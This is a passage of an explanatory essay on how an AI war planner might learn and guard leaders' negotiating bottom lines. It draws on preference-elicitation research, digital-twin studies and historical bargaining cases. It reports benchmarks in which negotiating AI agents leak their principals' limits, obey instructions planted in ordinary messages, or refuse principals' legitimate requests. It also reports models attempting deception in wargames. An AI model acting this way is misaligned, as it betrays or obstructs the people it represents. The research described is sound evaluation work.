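Asking leaders directly avoids the bluffing, provided they trust the staff, but it assumes they already have a preference to report. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out a preference while answering, so how the question is asked affects the answer.

His best-known evidence comes from experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein on pairs of bets. One bet offered a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they wanted, but named a higher price for the riskier bet when asked what each was worth. One explanation is that a question about money draws attention to the size of the prize. Similarly, A's leaders might choose X, with its guarantee, over W, with its extra land. But if the staff asked how many casualties each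 settlement was worth, the leaders might give the higher figure for W, because land, unlike a guarantee, comes in quantities.

The Bradley-Terry model can't correct for this, because it treats inconsistent answers as random scatter around fixed scores. If every question has the same form, more answers will make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to what the leaders would choose when a real offer arrives. The staff can at least ask in several forms. If the answers differ between forms, the model should report a range wide enough to include them all.

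### Better questions and honest uncertainty

A model can make good use of a few answers by asking first about whatever would most improve the decision at hand, an approach called *active elicitation*. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Craig Boutilier and colleagues, 2006) describes a version that keeps every set of values that fits the answers so far. For each possible decision, it calculates the *regret* under each set of values, meaning how much worse that decision would be than the best alternative. It then recommends the decision whose largest regret is smallest.

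Suppose B offers A the whole province with no guarantee and no prisoners. Two sets of weights fitted the leaders' ranking of Z, X, W and Y, and both are consistent with a floor of 50.

| Weights for province, guarantee, prisoners | Score of the offer | Regret if the planner accepts | Regret if the planner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 27, 13 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| 30, 40, 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

Accepting could leave the leaders 20 points worse off, compared with 10 for refusing, so under the rule the planner should refuse if it has to decide now. It could first ask the leaders whether they would rather have the whole province alone than W. If they would, only the first set of weights fits their answer, and the planner can accept without regret. If they prefer W, it should refuse. When the largest regret is already small, the planner doesn't need to ask.

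The method doesn't require anyone to say how likely each set of weights is, and it counts the harm of a needless refusal as well as that of a bad peace. But its limit on regret holds only if the true values are among the candidates. If land is worth less without a guarantee, no set of additive weights is correct, and the real regret could be larger than the table shows. An implausible candidate can also determine the decision, because the rule is based only on the worst case.

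Bayesian methods instead give each set of values a probability and revise the probabilities after every answer. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) does this for options with several criteria, using the Bradley-Terry formula for people's answers and also drawing on their response times. This produces a range of scores for each option. If the model estimates X at 55 with a standard deviation of 8, the chance that X is worse than fighting on is about 27%. For Z, at 60, it is about 11%. A planner given only the figures 55 and 60 would accept both options, but one given the ranges might refer both to the leaders.

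Researchers have begun to study whether language models can conduct such conversations. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to ask the questions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) evaluates whether, given incomplete preferences, they can choose correctly between asking a question, loosening a requirement, and acting on the information they have. An AI war planner would face the same choice, but its leaders might not accept a loosened requirement if it hadn't asked them first.

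### Experiments with consumers and survey respondents

Most evidence on predicting one person's choices comes from *digital twins*, language models that receive a person's earlier answers and predict new ones. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins from interviews and compared their predictions with the same people's answers to a large American social survey. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered two weeks apart. A score of 1 means that the twin's predictions matched the person's answers as well as the person's own answers matched two weeks apart.

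In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins scored 0.83 when given an interview and 0.86 when given an interview and survey answers. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on knowing the individual. The score was lower, at 0.66, in economic games where people divide money or decide whether to trust one another, which are closer to bargaining than a survey is.

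The largest public test, Twin-2K-500, has 2,058 respondents. Each answered 500 questions, and researchers hid 88 of them, spread over 17 tasks, from the model, according to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026). *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the basic digital twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 87.7% of people's consistency with their own answers. These twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

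Organising the evidence better improves predictions somewhat. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a system learned which earlier answers mattered for a pricing task. It raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in the other. The gain held for new people and new products, but only within that task. Knowing what someone will pay for shampoo may be of little help in predicting what they would concede on a border.

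Average accuracy is also a poor guide because leaders are unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict personality scores from people's writing and found that many models' predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population. Such predictions have a low average error because most people are near the average, but they are inaccurate for people who aren't, and a wartime leader may well be one of them. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

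Human reviewers may not notice such errors. In a survey for *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people estimated how five experimental changes, such as a different default option, had altered the answers of humans and of digital twins, and they were consistently more accurate about the humans. An adviser who knows the president well could still misjudge when the president's twin will be wrong.

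### Simulated leaders

Intelligence agencies have nevertheless started simulating leaders, mostly foreign ones. The CIA spent two years developing a chatbot that lets its analysts question virtual presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. The chatbot supports the agency's older practice of profiling leaders from spies' reports and public information. The report describes the tool as quick and cheap to build, but gives no figures on how often the chatbot's answers match what the real leaders do.

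In December 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that he does not trust the word of the leaders of America's main adversaries (Asharq Al-Awsat, *CIA Chief Says Russia Won't End Ukraine War this Winter*, 2026). If he is right, a simulation built largely on their speeches would repeat whatever they wanted others to believe. Secret intelligence could correct for that, and it gives the CIA an advantage over academic researchers.

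The Chinese company GoLaxy has used AI to build psychological profiles of 117 members of Congress and 2,000 other prominent Americans, according to Vanderbilt University researchers whose findings appear in The Cipher Brief (2025). The profiles were reportedly meant for targeting propaganda. A profile that shows which messages annoy or flatter someone can serve that purpose even if it contains nothing about the terms on which that person would end a war.

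Some wargames use AI to simulate the decisions of states or their leaders. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) examined a system that simulated, at a basic level, a hostile state's decisions in a NATO crisis in the Arctic. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), language models led two fictional nuclear powers. The models could announce one intention and act on another, and they attempted deception. A simulated leader can therefore bluff, but because the states were fictional, there is no real leader to compare it with. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would capture the quirks of individual people.

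So the tests on real politicians concern votes, while the detailed tests of individual preferences concern ordinary people answering surveys. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI for statecraft. Seven of those used games such as *Diplomacy*. The other five, on real statecraft, covered topics such as escalation in wargames and bias about disputed territory. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments may have run secret tests.

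A government could run a useful test of the model on its own leaders without publishing anything. The staff would write 40 hypothetical offers, have the model predict which ones the leaders would accept, and seal the predictions before the leaders answered. They would repeat some of the questions two weeks later, since the model can't be expected to match answers that the leaders don't repeat. Almost any model can predict that a president will refuse to surrender the capital, so the offers should be close to the least the leaders are expected to accept.

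## Secret bottom lines

A file of 40 offers close to a government's bottom line, with its leaders' answers, would show the enemy how little it needs to offer. So would a floor, a scoring formula or a ranked list.

In the original example, A's floor is 0.45 and B will concede up to 0.70. If neither side knows the other's limit and they happen to settle halfway, A gets 0.575. But if B learns A's floor and can make a final offer, it can offer 0.46, which A should accept because war is worth only 0.45 to it. A would lose more than a tenth of the territory through the disclosure. It would lose less if it also knew B's limit, since it could then hold out for a better share.

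A therefore has reason to hide a low floor and claim a higher one. B knows this, so it can't take A's word that it needs 0.60. This is the incentive to misrepresent in Fearon's explanation of war. It hurts A even when its floor really is 0.60, because B may think A is bluffing.

A detailed instruction reveals more to a thief than a single number does. Suppose B is ready to offer settlement X, which gives A 40% of the province and a full guarantee, and then steals A's scoring formula. With weights of 50, 35 and 15, X scores 55, but 31% of the province with the same guarantee would still clear A's floor of 50. B can therefore offer 9% less of the province than it had been willing to give up. A copy of a learned preference model would let B test thousands of draft offers before sending one.

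### Japan's fallback list in 1921

The American government learned a rival's fallback positions during the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, where the main naval powers negotiated limits on their largest warships. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed a ratio of ten for the United States to six for Japan. The Japanese delegation, under Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, wanted ten to seven. A small codebreaking office in New York, led by Herbert Yardley, was reading the cables between Katō and Tokyo.

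In *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, Markle (1985) reconstructed Tokyo's instructions of 28 November from the decoded cables. Katō was to seek 10:7 while avoiding a clash with the Americans and British, and could fall back to 10:6.5. After that, he could accept 10:6 if Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu* in place of an older ship and the powers reduced or froze their Pacific fortifications. He was to avoid Hughes's original 10:6 proposal if possible.

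Yardley's office decoded the message on 2 December, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a history published by the National Security Agency. The history concludes that Hughes "had only to continue to press" until Japan gave in. Yardley later compared the situation to playing stud poker after seeing the opponent's hidden card.

Markle gives the codebreakers less credit, arguing that the decoded cables mainly confirmed a plan Hughes already had. On 27 November, five days before Yardley's office decoded the fallback list, Hughes told the American ambassador in Tokyo that he would stand by his original proposal. The ambassador had also reported that Japan's government strongly wanted an agreement and probably wouldn't support Katō if he took an extreme position. The dates support Markle's view, although the cables may have made it easier for Hughes to hold out during the deadlock.

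The cables also exposed Japanese bluffs. Katō told Hughes on 2 December that the demand for 10:7 came from Tokyo, but earlier cables showed that his own delegation had proposed it. In another cable, the Japanese government told the delegation that it had guided newspapers to support the demand.

Japan still did better than the last position on its list. It accepted 10:6 in December but kept the *Mutsu* and won a freeze on fortifications in places such as Guam and the Philippines. Hughes gave up little by granting the freeze because he expected Congress to refuse money for those bases anyway. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, in The National Interest, makes the same point. An opponent who knows a side's minimum may still offer more if the opponent sacrifices little by doing so.

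Yardley revealed the codebreaking in a 1931 book, nine years after the conference ended. A government could likewise keep using a planner's instructions for years without knowing that an enemy had read them.

### Rabin's conditional offer in 1993

A bottom line can also leak through someone a leader trusts with it. On 3 August 1993, Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, secretly told Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state, that Israel would withdraw fully from the Golan Heights, which it had captured from Syria in 1967, if Syria met Israel's terms on peace and security. The Washington Institute reports that Rabin made the concession to Christopher, not to Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, and called it a "deposit".

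Brookings' *The Oslo Accords at 25* gives Rabin's side. He wanted Christopher to ask Assad hypothetically whether he would give Israel what it wanted if he got what he wanted, without revealing Israel's offer to withdraw. Christopher saw Assad the next day, and Assad agreed in principle but wanted to weaken most of the conditions. Rabin concluded that Christopher had actually made the offer, so Israel's withdrawal was now a given and Israel would have to bargain for everything it wanted in return.

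*The Syria-Israel Negotiations* (Seale, 1999/2000) gives an account closer to the Syrian position. Patrick Seale, a journalist and Assad biographer, reports that Christopher did state the conditions, telling Assad that Israel was ready to withdraw fully if Syria met its requirements on security and normal relations. Assad accepted that exchange but wanted the withdrawal to take six months instead of five years, and he rejected full diplomatic relations at the start.

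The accounts differ on what Christopher had permission to say. According to the news agency JTA's summary of a *Haaretz* report on secret records, American officials had promised not to raise the offer with Syria until Assad accepted Israel's terms. Eitan Haber, who ran Rabin's office, said in 1999 that Rabin shouted at Christopher for presenting the offer as an Israeli proposal instead of an American inference. According to another Washington Institute account, Rabin made a commitment to the United States but never to Syria, and American officials gradually came to treat a hypothetical offer as a full commitment.

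The accounts also disagree about whether Rabin meant his offer to Syria. Seale thinks it was probably a manoeuvre to soften Assad's opposition to the Oslo accords, which Israel was about to conclude with the Palestinians, and to frighten the Palestinians into concessions. In the Brookings account, Rabin preferred a deal with Syria and wanted to find out, before approving Oslo, whether he could get one. The timing and secrecy of the offer fit both explanations.

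The dispute continued after Rabin's death. In 1999, Assad insisted that Israel's new prime minister, Ehud Barak, confirm Rabin's offer to withdraw before talks could resume. According to Seale, Rabin had avoided American requests to write the offer down. A written text would have preserved his exact conditions, but it would also have been easier to leak.

An AI war planner could create the same problem by letting a mediator explore part of a package. Suppose A would give up half the province in return for a full security guarantee. If the mediator mentions the land first, B may treat that half as already conceded and start bargaining over the guarantee. The planner should release the two terms only together, in wording the mediator has agreed to deliver unchanged.

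### AI agents that state their own limits

Neither Katō nor Rabin told his opponent his minimum directly, but AI agents often disclose theirs. Liu (2026) found this in *Faithful Delegates?* using a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an agent negotiates for a person in everyday disputes over matters such as refunds, rent and medical bills. The test pairs each of 252 situations with seven tactics used by the other party, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The tactics include very low offers, false deadlines, requests for private facts, and instructions to the agent planted in ordinary messages.

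The agent's mandate has two thresholds. The agent may accept terms better than the first without asking. It must ask before accepting anything between the two, and may never accept terms worse than the second, which is the person's reservation value. One program simulates the person and answers requests for permission. Another simulates the other party by following fixed rules. If the agent states the person's reservation value, the second program offers exactly that and does not improve the offer.

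Liu measures how much the agent gains beyond the limit as a *surplus*:

(v − r) / (v* − r)

where v is the value of the deal, r is the reservation value, and v* is the best value the agent could get without breaching its duties. If A's limit is 0.45 and the best result it could get is 0.70, a settlement of 0.625 has a surplus of 0.70. A careful rule-based program averaged 0.70 in the test. When Liu added one sentence that disclosed its limit, its average surplus fell to 0. The other party's fixed rules guarantee that drop, so it shows the worst a disclosure can do, and a real opponent might exploit the information less fully.

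Liu then tested 17 open-weight language models on 1,435 of the scenarios. Depending on the model, they stated the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and all but one stated it more often than they broke it. Even Gemma-4-26B, the best model overall, sometimes stated its limit. In a billing dispute with an internet company, it asked for a credit of $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless the two sides agreed on at least $145. The company's program settled at $145.

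The models achieved the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 6% to 75% of scenarios, compared with 92% for the careful program. Of the 13,755 deals they made, 48% involved at least one breach. They also obeyed planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the relevant negotiations. One model handed over a passport number in response to a request in a fake compliance notice. An enemy could likewise use a diplomatic note to ask A's planner for its floor.

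In 30% of the situations, the person tightened the limit during the talks, and 13% of the deals that models made afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. If A's leaders raised the floor from 0.45 to 0.55 after a victory, an agent that made this mistake might still sign at 0.50.

Liu ran the models with little or no reasoning, and the largest had 120 billion parameters, so leading models may keep secrets better. The test also doesn't count paraphrases or hints, so the models may have revealed more than these figures show.

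### Secrecy and excessive refusal

Instructing a model to keep secrets can make it less likely to reach a deal. Liu gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, detailed instructions about loyalty and secrecy. The share of negotiations with a confidentiality breach fell from 54% to 35%, but the share that ended in a deal also fell, from 59% to 26%.

The instructions came from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), which introduced a test called PrincipalBench. It has 75 scenarios in which an agent represents one person, its principal, while talking to another who may pressure or flatter it. The agent can fail by revealing a secret, hinting that its principal is eager to settle, giving way under pressure, or refusing its principal's reasonable requests.

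Of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested, nine failed in 20% of cases or fewer. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75% of cases, mostly because they refused legitimate requests. These three leaked in only about 3% of cases. A planner that behaved like them might hide A's floor from B but also refuse to discuss it with A's own staff.

Labelling messages to show whether the agent was talking to its principal or to an outsider reduced one kind of mistaken refusal from nine of twelve cases to three. The other methods Li and Shi tried, including further training, either reduced leaks but increased refusals or did the reverse. They suspect that this tradeoff is unavoidable, but their training experiments used small models with 8 billion parameters, and larger models might do better on both measures.

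### Inferring a limit from the pattern of offers

An agent that never mentions its floor can still reveal it by the way it concedes. Suppose A opens at 0.90 and plans to concede in equal steps until it reaches its floor in the tenth round. After two rounds, it asks for 0.81. If B guesses the plan, it can multiply the 0.09 concession by five to get the total planned concession of 0.45, then subtract that from 0.90 to get a floor of 0.45.

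Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, tested this kind of inference on 3,000 simulated price negotiations. The buyer's offer in round t was

oₜ = o₁ + (θ − o₁) × (t/T)^α

where o₁ is the opening offer, θ is the buyer's secret budget, T is the last round, and α controls how quickly the buyer concedes. Three machine-learning programs, trained on other negotiations, tried to estimate the budget from the offers. They came within 5% of the full range of possible budgets in 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would have succeeded about 10% of the time.

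Rani then added random variation to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, which cut the programs' success rate to between 32.5% and 40%. The variation also reduced the share of negotiations that reached a deal from 97% to about 90%. It made negotiations last over 40% longer, and in a war, extra rounds of talks can mean more deaths.

Encryption can't prevent this kind of leak because the opponent has to see the offers. But the simulated buyer's budget was unusually easy to infer, since the formula always raises its offer to the budget in the last round. A planner could instead concede towards a target well above its floor, so that its offers would reveal much less about the floor.

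### Opponents who fail to use what they know

Learning a side's limit helps its opponent only if the opponent can exploit the information. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five language models bargained with copies of themselves over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. In some negotiations, only one side knew the other's limit. Theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the surplus, but on average it got only 28% to 42%. The uninformed side made ambitious demands, and the informed side conceded towards them. The informed models often made misleading claims about their own limits, but this didn't get them better prices.

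A government shouldn't rely on its enemy having this weakness, because training can change how a model bargains. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a buyer. In the condition it had trained on, prices moved in its favour by about 45% of the surplus. It also became less honest. When they trained one model to play both sides, it reached fewer deals than the untrained model did.

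Li and Shi report that Anthropic has described a similar tradeoff. Training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents contributed to dishonest behaviour. Opus 4.8, which did not have that training, was more honest but worse at negotiating. Training a planner to mislead the enemy about its floor might therefore make it less truthful with its own leaders.

### Withholding or falsifying the floor

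Leaders could keep the true floor to themselves. For example, they could tell the planner to accept any share of at least 0.60 and refer lower offers to them. If B stole that instruction, it would learn only that 0.60 was enough, and A would still get 0.15 more than war is worth. But the leaders would have to judge every lower offer themselves, and the planner could not determine whether an offer of 0.50 was better than a new offensive. Its instructions would also have to specify that 0.60 is the threshold for referring offers, not the value of fighting on.

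Giving the planner a false floor is more dangerous. Suppose the leaders overstate their floor as 0.60, hoping that a leak would mislead B. The planner would then reject some offers that are better than war, such as 0.55.

The lie can also distort the military plan. The planner estimates p at 0.6, and the floor is p − cA, so from a floor of 0.60 it concludes that cA is 0, meaning its leaders don't mind the losses from war. It then considers an offensive that would raise p to 0.75 but cause much heavier losses, with a true cA of 0.35. The leaders would value this plan at 0.40, less than the 0.45 they expect from the current one. But the planner gives the losses no weight, so it compares 0.75 with 0.60 and recommends the offensive.

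A planner might eventually learn that its leaders exaggerate and start subtracting 0.15 from every floor they state. It would then set the floor too low when they told the truth.

### Separating the planner from the negotiator

A better arrangement is for the planner to have the leaders' true values while a separate agent negotiates and receives only its current demand and a target. The negotiator could not reveal a floor it had never received, and its concessions would not follow a path towards that floor.

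A negotiating agent that has been given its bottom line can still disclose it, even if a safeguard restricts the deals it can make. Liu tested ordinary code that blocked unauthorised deals. The code eliminated agreements worse than the bottom line, but confidentiality breaches still occurred in 57% of negotiations because it didn't check what the agent wrote.

If the planner and the negotiator are separate, spies can target the messages between them. By January 1922, the Washington talks had moved on to which Pacific islands the freeze on fortifications would cover. American codebreakers read Katō's cables urging compromise and watched Tokyo give way in stages. At one point, the Japanese government said changing the published text was impossible but suggested an annex that would achieve much the same thing. So sending a negotiator one concession at a time reveals less in any single message,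 but an enemy who reads every message can still learn each new minimum the negotiator may accept.

The arrangement also slows the talks, because the negotiator must refer every unexpected offer to the planner. According to Markle, one Japanese delegate complained that it was awkward to keep asking Tokyo for instructions.

### Comparing limits blindly

The two sides could also submit their limits to a system that reveals only whether a zone of agreement exists. A trusted mediator could run it, or the sides could use *secure multi-party computation*, a cryptographic method that calculates an answer from both sides' inputs without showing either side what the other entered. If A entered 0.45 and B entered 0.70, the system would report that a zone exists, and it could also propose the midpoint, 0.575.

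If B could use the system repeatedly, it could enter different false limits and see which ones produced a zone. Each answer could halve the range of possible floors, so five tests would locate A's floor to within about 0.03. Allowing only one comparison would prevent this, but each side could still gain by exaggerating. If A entered 0.55 instead of 0.45, the midpoint would rise to 0.625. But if B also entered 0.50 instead of 0.70, the system would report no zone, even though their true limits overlapped.

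No system can remove this problem in general. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller, a result that Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite. In the theorem, each side knows only its own value for the good. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. No procedure can then meet all four of these conditions:

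- Honesty is each side's best strategy if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- The procedure needs no outside subsidy.
- The good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best procedure without a subsidy then produces a trade only if the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher, even though trades with a smaller gap could also benefit both sides.

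Secret bottom lines can be less of an obstacle to avoiding war than to making a sale. If both sides know p and are unsure only about each other's costs, a settlement that gives A p is better than war for both. If p is 0.6, A's floor is below 0.6 and B's limit is above it, whatever their costs. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), show that a procedure can therefore guarantee peace in this case. But they find that no procedure can do so if the secret is military strength and the costs of war are low enough.

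Suppose A knows whether its chance of winning a war is 0.8 (strong) or 0.4 (weak), while B thinks the two are equally likely. Whoever won, fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.05 of the disputed prize. A strong A therefore needs at least 0.75 of the prize to settle. A weak A would pretend to be strong if that earned it a larger share, so any procedure that always avoids war must give a weak A the same share as a strong one, at least 0.75. But B puts A's chance of winning at 0.6 on average, so it would rather fight than concede more than 0.65, and no procedure can always avoid war. If each side instead lost 0.10 by fighting, a strong A would accept 0.70 and B would concede 0.70, so peace would just be possible.

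A side may refuse to use a peaceful procedure if it expects to do better by bluffing. In the earlier example of a single final demand, A preferred to ask for 0.90 and risk war when it could have been sure of 0.70.

A system for a real war would also have to compare whole settlements, so each side would need to enter a scoring formula or a list of acceptable terms. If A's staff entered the mistaken weights of 65, 20 and 15, the system might propose settlement W, which A's leaders consider worse than war. A mediator who could see the weights might question them, but encryption would hide them.

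## Unformed, disputed and deliberately vague bottom lines

When a planner asks whether an offer is good enough and gets no clear answer, the leaders may have no bottom line to hide. The leader may not have decided, the leadership may disagree, or the leader may have chosen to stay vague. All three look alike from outside because the government either says nothing or says several different things.

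The staff could try to tell unformed, disputed and deliberately vague bottom lines apart by putting the same specific offers to each leader in private and repeating some a week later. A leader who hasn't decided will say so, or give answers that change. Leaders who disagree will give steady answers that conflict. A leader who is being vague on purpose may answer readily but refuse to have the answer written down.

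### The British War Cabinet in May 1940

By late May 1940 the German army had trapped most of Britain's army around Dunkirk, and France wanted to ask Benito Mussolini, the dictator of still-neutral Italy, to mediate. Britain's War Cabinet argued about the proposal for three days. Its five members were Winston Churchill, who had been prime minister for little more than two weeks; Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary; Neville Chamberlain, Churchill's predecessor; and Clement Attlee and Arthur Greenwood of the Labour Party.

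The Museum of the Prime Minister's *The Cabinet Crisis, May 1940* quotes the minutes. Halifax was willing to discuss terms if they left Britain independent. According to Halifax, Churchill said on 26 May that he would be thankful for such terms, even at the cost of some territory, but a day later seemed to him to be ruling out everything except a fight to the finish. When Halifax pressed him, Churchill called the question "quite unreal". He said he would not join France in asking for terms, but would consider an offer if told what it was.

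The ministers agreed on part of a bottom line. Churchill and Halifax both thought Britain could not accept limits on its rearmament. They never settled whether it could give up Malta or Gibraltar, and Halifax wanted any approach to Italy to avoid "geographical precision". Chamberlain thought the ministers would have no difficulty deciding what was essential if they had concrete proposals in front of them.

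*To continue alone?* (2010), a chapter of a book on British cabinets and foreign policy, finds that Halifax's colleagues were at first in "genuine indecision", while Churchill knew what he wanted. So most of the War Cabinet had an unformed bottom line, and its two leading members, Churchill and Halifax, disagreed. Churchill gained an advantage by asking the military chiefs about Britain's prospects if Germany offered terms that would put the country "entirely at the mercy of Germany", rather than terms that left it independent. Whoever writes the questions put to an AI war planner's leaders will have similar influence.

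The dispute was also about forecasts. Churchill put the odds against decent terms at a thousand to one, and argued that Britain would get no worse terms if it fought on and lost. Halifax replied that Britain might get better terms before France fell and German bombers reached Britain's aircraft factories. On 28 May the ministers rejected the French proposal but did not rule out approaching Mussolini later. They had decided not to ask for terms but had not decided which terms they would accept, so a planner working from their decision would not have known how to answer an offer.

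### One condition or four in August 1945

Japan's leaders had more definite positions, but they could not agree on one. On 9 August 1945, three days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the six members of the Supreme War Direction Council discussed the Potsdam Declaration, the Allies' terms for surrender. Three members would accept it if the emperor kept his position. The other three also required that Japan disarm its own forces, hold its own war crimes trials and remain unoccupied. The council could act only if it was unanimous.

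Prime Minister Kantarō Suzuki favoured the single condition but told the emperor's adviser that the council had agreed on four. The historian Richard Frank, writing for the National WWII Museum, presumes that Suzuki saw this as the most that all six members would support. A planner that accepted only what every member accepted would also have chosen the four conditions, since even the three who most wanted peace would have been glad to get them. But former ministers warned that the Allies would treat such an offer as a rejection, so terms that every leader would accept may still be the wrong ones to propose.

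Early on 10 August the emperor broke the deadlock in favour of the single condition. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946), in July he had secretly told an envoy to accept any terms he could get. At a conference with the emperor on 8 June, the six members had given their official opinions but not their real feelings. The navy's chief of staff said nobody had spoken for peace at another meeting that week because it was hard to do so in front of so many people. A planner that learned from those meetings would have inferred that the leadership was united and determined to fight.

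The United States Strategic Bombing Survey also traces the problem to the start of the war, which Japan entered without "concrete minimum or maximum objectives". Japan's leaders had never set a bottom line, and by 1945 they were divided over what it should be.

### American aims in the Iran war of 2026

Historians can classify the cases of 1940 and 1945 because they have minutes and interviews, but the evidence on the American war with Iran is so far mostly public statements. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. On 2 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that this was "not a so-called regime change war". On 6 March President Donald Trump wrote that there would be no deal except "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER!", to be followed by the selection of acceptable leaders (both quoted in Michigan Public, 2026).

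In one speech on 9 March, Trump called the war a "short-term excursion" and said "we haven't won enough" (Fortune, 2026). Michigan Public (2026) later reported that the demand for surrender had softened. On 13 March Trump said it didn't matter whether Iran announced a surrender, as long as the United States was dominant. On 23 March he said "There's automatically a regime change", because Iran's previous leaders were dead.

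In June the two governments agreed a memorandum of understanding that ended the war but left the hardest issues open. As the signing approached, some of Trump's main objectives appeared unfulfilled, although his administration called its aims clear and unchanging (Price, 2026, *As officials again say Iran war could soon end*). CNN reported that by September the administration wanted further talks to cover only Iran's nuclear programme, while Iran wanted to resolve the dispute over the Strait of Hormuz (cited in Benari, 2026, *Trump administration wants Iran talks focused on nuclear program, not Hormuz*).

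Trump's public statements about a deal with Iran were still changing in the autumn. On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, he wrote that a deal "could happen", according to Al-Monitor's *US signals progress in Iran talks to avert flare-up* (2026). On 12 November he said the United States didn't need one because "we've got their money … and we've got their Strait!" The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) judges that he was unlikely either to pursue an agreement or to escalate.

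By early December, Qatar had given the United States and Iran a draft interim agreement, according to Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Under the draft, the United States would lift its naval blockade and release some Iranian assets, and Iran would admit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement with Oman that Washington opposes, and nuclear talks would follow. Iran was studying the draft, and the White House had not responded to it. On 3 December, Vice President JD Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to coordinate the message to Iran. Ravid's *Scoop* (2026) reported that no direct talks were planned, mainly because Iran insisted on preconditions. Iran's foreign minister said on 6 December that his country would not leave the negotiations, according to Vedomosti's *Аракчи: Иран не выйдет из переговоров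 с США* (2026).

Disagreement among leaders is the weakest explanation for the March statements. Trump and Hegseth did contradict each other on regime change, but Hegseth also said it was up to Trump whether the war was at "the beginning, the middle or the end". Deliberate vagueness is more plausible, because a demand that can shrink from surrender to dominance lets a president declare victory at almost any point. But it is hard to see what Trump gained by contradicting himself within one speech, and a simpler explanation is that he had not decided on a bottom line. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, concluded that the administration had no plan. Tannehill (2026) likewise argues in *‘Negotiations’ Aren’t the Answer in Iran or Ukraine* that Trump started the war without identifying clear aims.

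Both are critics of the president. Public demands can also shift because a leader is bluffing or has a new forecast. Churchill's speeches in 1940 did not reveal how undecided his colleagues were. The evidence therefore suggests that the bottom line was unformed in March, but it does not show which condition, if any, explains the silence over Qatar's draft.

### Scoring with a set of formulas

A single scoring formula can't represent a leader who hasn't decided between two settlements. Standard utility theory assumes *completeness*, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. The economist Robert Aumann dropped this assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He proved that, under mild conditions, some scoring formula still matches every preference the person has. But that formula also ranks options the person hasn't ranked,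 and the scores don't show which rankings are the person's own.

The remedy is to use a set of formulas. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that a suitable set can represent incomplete preferences exactly: the person ranks one option at least as high as another only when every formula in the set does. If U is the set and u(s) is the score that formula u gives to settlement s, the planner's rule is:

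- accept s if u(s) ≥ u(fighting on) for every u in U
- reject s if u(s) < u(fighting on) for every u in U
- treat s as undecided otherwise.

The dominance rule gives the same three verdicts without any weights, but it usually leaves more settlements undecided.

Suppose the weights of 65, 20 and 15 for the province, the guarantee and the prisoners are the sincere view of A's defence minister rather than a recording error. The foreign minister's weights are 50, 35 and 15. Both ministers value continued fighting at 50.

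| Settlement | Foreign minister's score | Defence minister's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: 60% of the province, prisoners | 45 | 54 | Undecided |
| X: 40%, full guarantee | 55 | 46 | Undecided |
| Y: 80% | 40 | 52 | Undecided |
| Z: 20%, full guarantee, prisoners | 60 | 48 | Undecided |
| 60%, full guarantee | 65 | 59 | Accept |
| 30%, prisoners | 30 | 34.5 | Reject |

Averaging the two ministers' weights gives W 49.5, X 50.5, Y 46 and Z 54, so the planner would accept X and Z and refuse W and Y. These are the foreign minister's verdicts on all four, so the defence minister gains nothing from what looks like a compromise.

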